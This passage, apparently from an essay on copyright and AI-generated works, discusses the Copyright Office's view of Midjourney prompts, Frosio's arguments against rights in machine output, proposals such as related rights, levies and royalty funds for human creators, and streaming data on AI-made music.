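The comparison with photographers is harder to dismiss. The Office points out that photographers don't own everything in their pictures either. In *Harney v. Sony*, a court held that the photographer of a father carrying his daughter had no copyright in their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. But such a photographer can still own the copyright in what he contributed. By the same logic, someone whose prompt determined the composition and the light should own those features, even if the machine filled in the rest. The Office avoids this conclusion by arguing that prompts for Midjourney supplied only ideas.

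That claim is about software that has since changed. The Office relied on Midjourney's own warning to users that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. It also found no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. In a footnote, it set aside newer models, available since early 2025, that let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. With one of those, Ben could keep the heron and move only the rain, then keep the rain and change the light, instead of leaving each new version to chance. A ruling on Allen's 2022 picture may not help Ben much, because the court is reviewing the Office's decision on the evidence the Office had at the time.

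## Whether to reward machine output, and how scholars have responded

Even if a machine's song has no author, a parliament could still give somebody the exclusive right to sell it. Whether it should is the other main question in Frosio's 2020 chapter for Burri and colleagues, which works through the options. The answer depends on whether the right would lead to works that nobody would otherwise make, and on how it would affect people who write songs themselves. Most of the other scholars in this debate were not replying to Frosio, and some wrote before he did.

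### What copyright is for

People disagree about whether to reward machine output partly because they disagree about why copyright exists. Personality theory, which goes back to Kant, Fichte and Hegel, treats a work as an extension of its maker's personality. It has the most influence in civil-law countries such as France. On this theory, nobody has a claim to a song that doesn't express someone's personality, even if many people enjoy it.

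Incentive theory dominates in the United States and other common-law countries. It leaves more room for a right in machine output, because its main aim is to increase the supply of works, and who made them matters less. Some of the scholars Frosio cites in the 2020 study argue that a work benefits the public just as much if a computer produced it. Although the computer needs no incentive, the people who build, train or instruct it might. Frosio returned to the subject in 2022 in a chapter of the *Research Handbook on Intellectual Property and Artificial Intelligence*. Its title, "Four Theories in Search of an A(I)uthor", suggests that he was by then considering more than these two theories.

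Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks some of the support for a right comes from people who see that machine output is worth money and conclude that the law should protect it. Gervais (2019), in *Can Machines be Authors?*, calls this "a normative error", and he is right that the conclusion doesn't follow. A recipe may be worth a great deal to a restaurant, but copyright doesn't stop a rival from cooking the same dish.

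### When a right would bring about more works

An exclusive right leads to a new work only if the work costs more to make than its maker could earn without the right, but less than they could earn with it. A novel that takes three years to write may well fall into that gap. But if the café owner's song about rain costs ten pence to generate, anyone who expects ten pence worth of money or fun from it will generate it without the right, so the right would add very few songs like it.

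In *Why should EU copyright protection be reduced to realise the innovation benefits*, the Brussels think tank Bruegel makes the related argument that there is no longer much reason to pirate a work, because generating a new one costs about as little as copying. This is convincing for background music, since a bar can generate its own instead of copying, but less so for a hit. If a record label spends £20,000 promoting a song, a rival will want to sell that song rather than a new one, and if no right protects the hit, the rival can do so without sharing the cost of promotion.

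The best incentive argument is about promoting and distributing machine output, which can still be expensive, rather than making it. Even then, a record label could pay a person to rewrite the lyrics of a machine-generated song and would own the copyright in those lyrics. Bruegel points out that, in practice, protection for the human part of a mixed work extends to the whole.

Developers have large costs, but Frosio lists other ways to recover them, including patents, copyright in the software, the EU's special right in databases, and competition law. He concludes that anyone proposing a new incentive should first prove empirically that it is needed and would benefit culture as a whole. He quotes Jane Ginsburg and Luke Budiardjo, who wrote that without such evidence it would be "imprudent (and premature)" to design a regime for works without authors.

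Frosio also expects that granting rights in machine output would harm human creators. Their work could lose value, and they could lose jobs. They might stop publishing for fear of infringing those rights, and standardised material could crowd out more varied work. He ends the 2020 study by imagining "infinite AI monkeys" that use up what is left for others.

The fear of infringement needs some qualification, because a composer who independently arrives at a melody that a machine also generated has not copied it and so does not infringe copyright. But she might have to prove that she never heard it, and a company that had posted ten million melodies online could threaten many composers with lawsuits before any case reached a judge. Under a right that ignored independent creation, as patents do, she could be liable even if she had never heard the melody.

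The crowding-out of human creators does not depend on copyright in the same way. A magazine that replaces an illustrator with an image generator saves money whether or not it owns the picture. Refusing to protect machine output therefore won't save the illustrator's job by itself, although it may help a little, since a film studio that wants to own its characters has a reason to keep paying people to design them.

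### Who would hold the right

The main options differ in who gains and who pays.

| Option | Who gains | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Public domain | Anyone who wants to reuse the output | Businesses that promote output which rivals then copy |
| Right for the developer | The company behind the generator | Users, and later creators who need permission |
| Right for the user | People who run generators, especially in bulk | Later creators and audiences |
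| Related right | Whoever lawmakers decide to reward for investing | Later creators and audiences, perhaps for a shorter time |

Leaving the output in the public domain is the simplest option, but some defenders of human artists criticize it. In 2024, Jacques and Flynn warned in *Protecting Human Creativity in AI-Generated Music* that letting anyone freely reuse machine-made content may deter human creators from producing new works.

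It also requires courts to know which works a machine made. Frosio describes a test for this proposed by the legal scholar Bruce Boyden. Someone who claims copyright in AI output would have to prove that it foreseeably contains a meaning they wanted to convey. This would reverse the usual presumption in favour of the person named on the work. But people who lie about using a machine are unlikely to admit that the test applies to them.

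Giving the right to the developer has one well-known precedent. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), an English judge credited the programmer as author of the images on screen in a snooker video game, because he had designed the game's appearance and rules. The judge held that the player had contributed nothing artistic. Frosio doubts that this reasoning applies to systems that learn from examples, because the developer no longer determines what a particular picture looks like. He adds that developers already own their software, so a right in the output would reward them twice. Such a right could also give one company a claim to everything its customers make.

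The user is closer to the result. Frosio cites the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, who thinks it fair to give some rights to a person who uses a generator for its intended purpose, since the work would not exist otherwise. American law similarly gives a person who tapes a jazz performance copyright in the recording. In a 2020 draft report, the European Parliament recommended giving ownership to whoever lawfully prepares and publishes a work made with AI, unless the technology's designer had reserved that use. The stated aim was to encourage such works. But Frosio thinks a copyright would be hard to justify, even as an incentive, if the user only pressed a button.

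Some scholars would reach the same result by treating the machine as the user's employee. Frosio objects, as he does to the comparison with companies, that a human must first have created the work. The approach also has practical difficulties. In France, for example, the contract must expressly transfer the rights to the employer, and a machine cannot sign a contract.

A few writers would make the machine the author and immediately transfer its rights to a person. Frosio thinks it too early to change the law for machines that may never exist, and the idea has gained little official support since. A committee report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2026) treats it as obvious that an AI tool cannot hold rights.

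That leaves a related right, which could avoid the problem of originality altogether. The proposals Frosio collects in the 2020 study vary a great deal:

- Jani McCutcheon suggests a right modelled on the EU's database right, which protects investment and requires no author.
- Enrico Bonadio and Luke McDonagh describe a narrow right of about three years, with generous exceptions for other users.
- Japan considered protecting only output that had become popular, much as trademark law protects a brand's reputation. A company could then gain nothing by generating millions of obscure works and waiting to sue.
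- Another proposal would reward whoever first publishes the output. EU law already gives a 25-year right to a person who publishes an old, previously unpublished work after its copyright has run out.

The Japanese plan has the best safeguard against bulk claims, but it gives the right to whoever created the AI, which raises Frosio's objection about paying developers twice. A right for the first publisher fits the incentive argument best, because the money still at risk is the money spent on promotion. However, twenty-five years is a long time to recover the cost of promoting a song.

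If lawmakers insist on creating a right, Frosio prefers a related right for users who put "meaningful labor and effort" into the output. Ben, who revised his heron prompt three hundred times, might qualify, but Ana, who wrote a single prompt, would not. The right would give Ben some protection in countries where he cannot get copyright in the unedited picture. That seems fair to him, but the incentive argument for it is weak, because he made the heron without any promise of a right.

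### Responsibility and human rights

Gervais favours the public domain for output in which the machine made the relevant choices. He thinks that if copyright is meant to create incentives, giving them to machine productions "may mean fewer human ones". His second argument doesn't depend on predicting the market. An author who can be sued for what she writes can fairly ask for rights in it, such as having her name on the text or stopping others from copying it. A machine can't accept responsibility for libel or infringement, so he thinks there should be no copyright in what it writes.

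But somebody can usually be sued. If the café owner plays a generated song that libels the mayor, the mayor can sue her, and by Gervais's reasoning her responsibility might seem to earn her a right. He could reply that the machine's autonomous decisions break the causal link between her and the song. That reply is reasonable, but it makes his argument depend mainly on causation. Responsibility alone could not be enough in any case, because a newspaper may be liable for a reader's letter it prints without being its author.

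Christophe Geiger, a law professor at Luiss University in Rome, starts from human rights, which protect the moral and material interests of authors, who are human. *Elaborating a Human Rights Friendly Copyright Framework For Generative AI* (Geiger, 2024) makes human creators "the point of reference" for any reform. In lecture slides, Geiger (2025) adds that human rights do not protect machines or the people who operate them, and do not guarantee that investors in AI will get their money back.

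This defeats the claim that AI companies are entitled to a right in the output, but a parliament could still create one as ordinary economic policy, as many have for record producers. Geiger also argues that the right to science and culture supports a right to train generative systems, because people use them to find new forms of expression. *Generative AI, Digital Constitutionalism and Copyright*, which draws on his work, suggests combining this right to train with a statutory licence, so that developers could use protected works without asking each author but would have to pay.

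### Paying human creators instead

Frosio's abstract promises suggestions for limiting the disruption to creatives but does not list them. Jacques and Flynn, who teach at the University of Liverpool, propose charging AI companies when they sell AI-generated music, which would not require anyone to own the music. They would charge at the point of sale because it is hard to trace which songs in the training data influenced a particular result.

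Jacques and Flynn first consider a tax. France has charged music streaming services 1.2% of their revenue since 2024 to pay for a national music centre, and Canada has introduced a 5% charge to support Canadian content. Spotify responded by withdrawing its support from two French festivals, and subscription prices went up. Jacques and Flynn also worry that a tax leaves musicians dependent on whichever party is in power.

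Martin Senftleben has proposed a second possibility, a levy. AI providers would pay a share of their advertising or subscription income to collecting societies, the bodies that gather royalties for composers and performers. Nobody would have to calculate how much human music the machines had replaced, and artists who use AI to create their own work could be exempt. Jacques and Flynn object that collecting societies pay only their members and tend to favour the popular ones.

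Jacques and Flynn prefer a royalty fund like the one American musicians won in the 1940s. In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making recordings, because "canned music" was taking work from people who played live. The dispute ended with record companies paying into a fund for each record they produced. The union spent the money on free concerts in the United States and Canada, and paid the musicians at union rates. Jacques and Flynn want AI companies to pay into a modern version, which British musicians' organisations would run jointly to support local music and the genres most at risk from machines.

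The idea is attractive because it puts money into live human work without adding new exclusive rights. The comparison is weaker on bargaining power. Record companies in 1942 needed musicians in the studio, so a strike hurt them. AI companies already have much of the music they need. Jacques and Flynn note that Suno, the maker of a music generator, has acknowledged training on tens of millions of recordings. A strike today would threaten only the supply of new music, so a fund would probably need legislation. Whoever ran it would also have to choose which musicians to pay, and could end up favouring insiders as the collecting societies do.

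It is also unclear who would bear the cost. A briefing for the European Parliament (2025) finds that consumers, not AI firms, ultimately pay most of the cost of copyright royalties. Jacques and Flynn cite more encouraging evidence that levies on copying devices have not noticeably raised prices in the countries that have them. A music generator with many free rivals might have to absorb a charge, while a dominant one could pass it on to its customers.

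### Evidence on creative workers and markets

Music streaming is a good test of whether machine output needs an incentive, because platforms can count the tracks they receive. The streaming service Deezer (October 2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and that on peak days they made up more than half of all uploads. Few of these tracks are likely to qualify for copyright in the United States or the EU, yet people upload them. It therefore seems unlikely that a lack of copyright is causing a shortage of machine-made songs.

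Frosio's prediction of a swamped marketplace looks right for uploads, but so far not for listening. By Deezer's count, AI tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, meaning somebody faked listeners to collect royalties. If that rate still held, plays of AI tracks by real people would make up only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Many uploaders seem to want royalties more than an audience, and an exclusive right would not discourage them.

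Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so the figures partly reflect its own policy. They could be very different on a platform that promoted cheap AI music. The figures are also weak evidence about illustrators and composers of advertising music, whose income depends on commissions from clients rather than on what listeners choose to play.

Most of the evidence about the workers themselves concerns AI training. The Institute for the Future of Work cites two British reports, *AI and the Novel* and *Brave New World*, which found that most creatives believe AI developers have scraped their work without consent. This finding concerns their beliefs and doesn't measure lost income. The European Parliament briefing reports empirical evidence that creators reduce their output once they learn that their works are being used to train AI.

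If that holds generally, it reverses the incentive argument. In 2020 the Parliament's draft report proposed encouraging people to make works with AI. Five years later, its briefing discussed how to keep human creators producing, because AI also depends on a steady supply of good new work. Incentive theory can support paying those creators without supporting a right in the machine's output. The evidence on homogenised culture is less direct, but Zhou and Lee found that artists' visual style became less novel after they adopted image generators, which fits Frosio's concern.

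### The chapter's readers and Frosio's later work

By June 2026, SSRN had recorded 1,964 downloads of Frosio's chapter and 6,444 views of its abstract. That is a decent audience for a handbook chapter, but downloads don't measure agreement. There is little sign of published debate about its argument. Jacques and Flynn cite a different Frosio chapter, "Should we ban generative AI...", when they write that machines typically need no incentive to create, and again when they discuss how levies treat private and professional copying differently.

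Frosio himself soon turned to infringement. He opens the abstract of "Generative AI in Court" with "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song that imitated Drake and The Weeknd without their involvement. He then discusses lawsuits by Getty Images, by the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, and by the comedian Sarah Silverman with other authors. He asks whether AI's learning process and its output can infringe copyright, the two questions he had left out in 2020. He attributes the lawsuits both to rightsholders' wish to keep control over technology that repurposes their content and to the threat that AI poses to human creative work.

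This widens the project but does not change what he had said about incentives. The full title of the chapter that Jacques and Flynn cite may be a better clue to where he was heading. In it, "inclusive creativity" is an alternative to both banning generative AI and subsidising it. He had also wanted inclusivity for fans and remixers in 2018.
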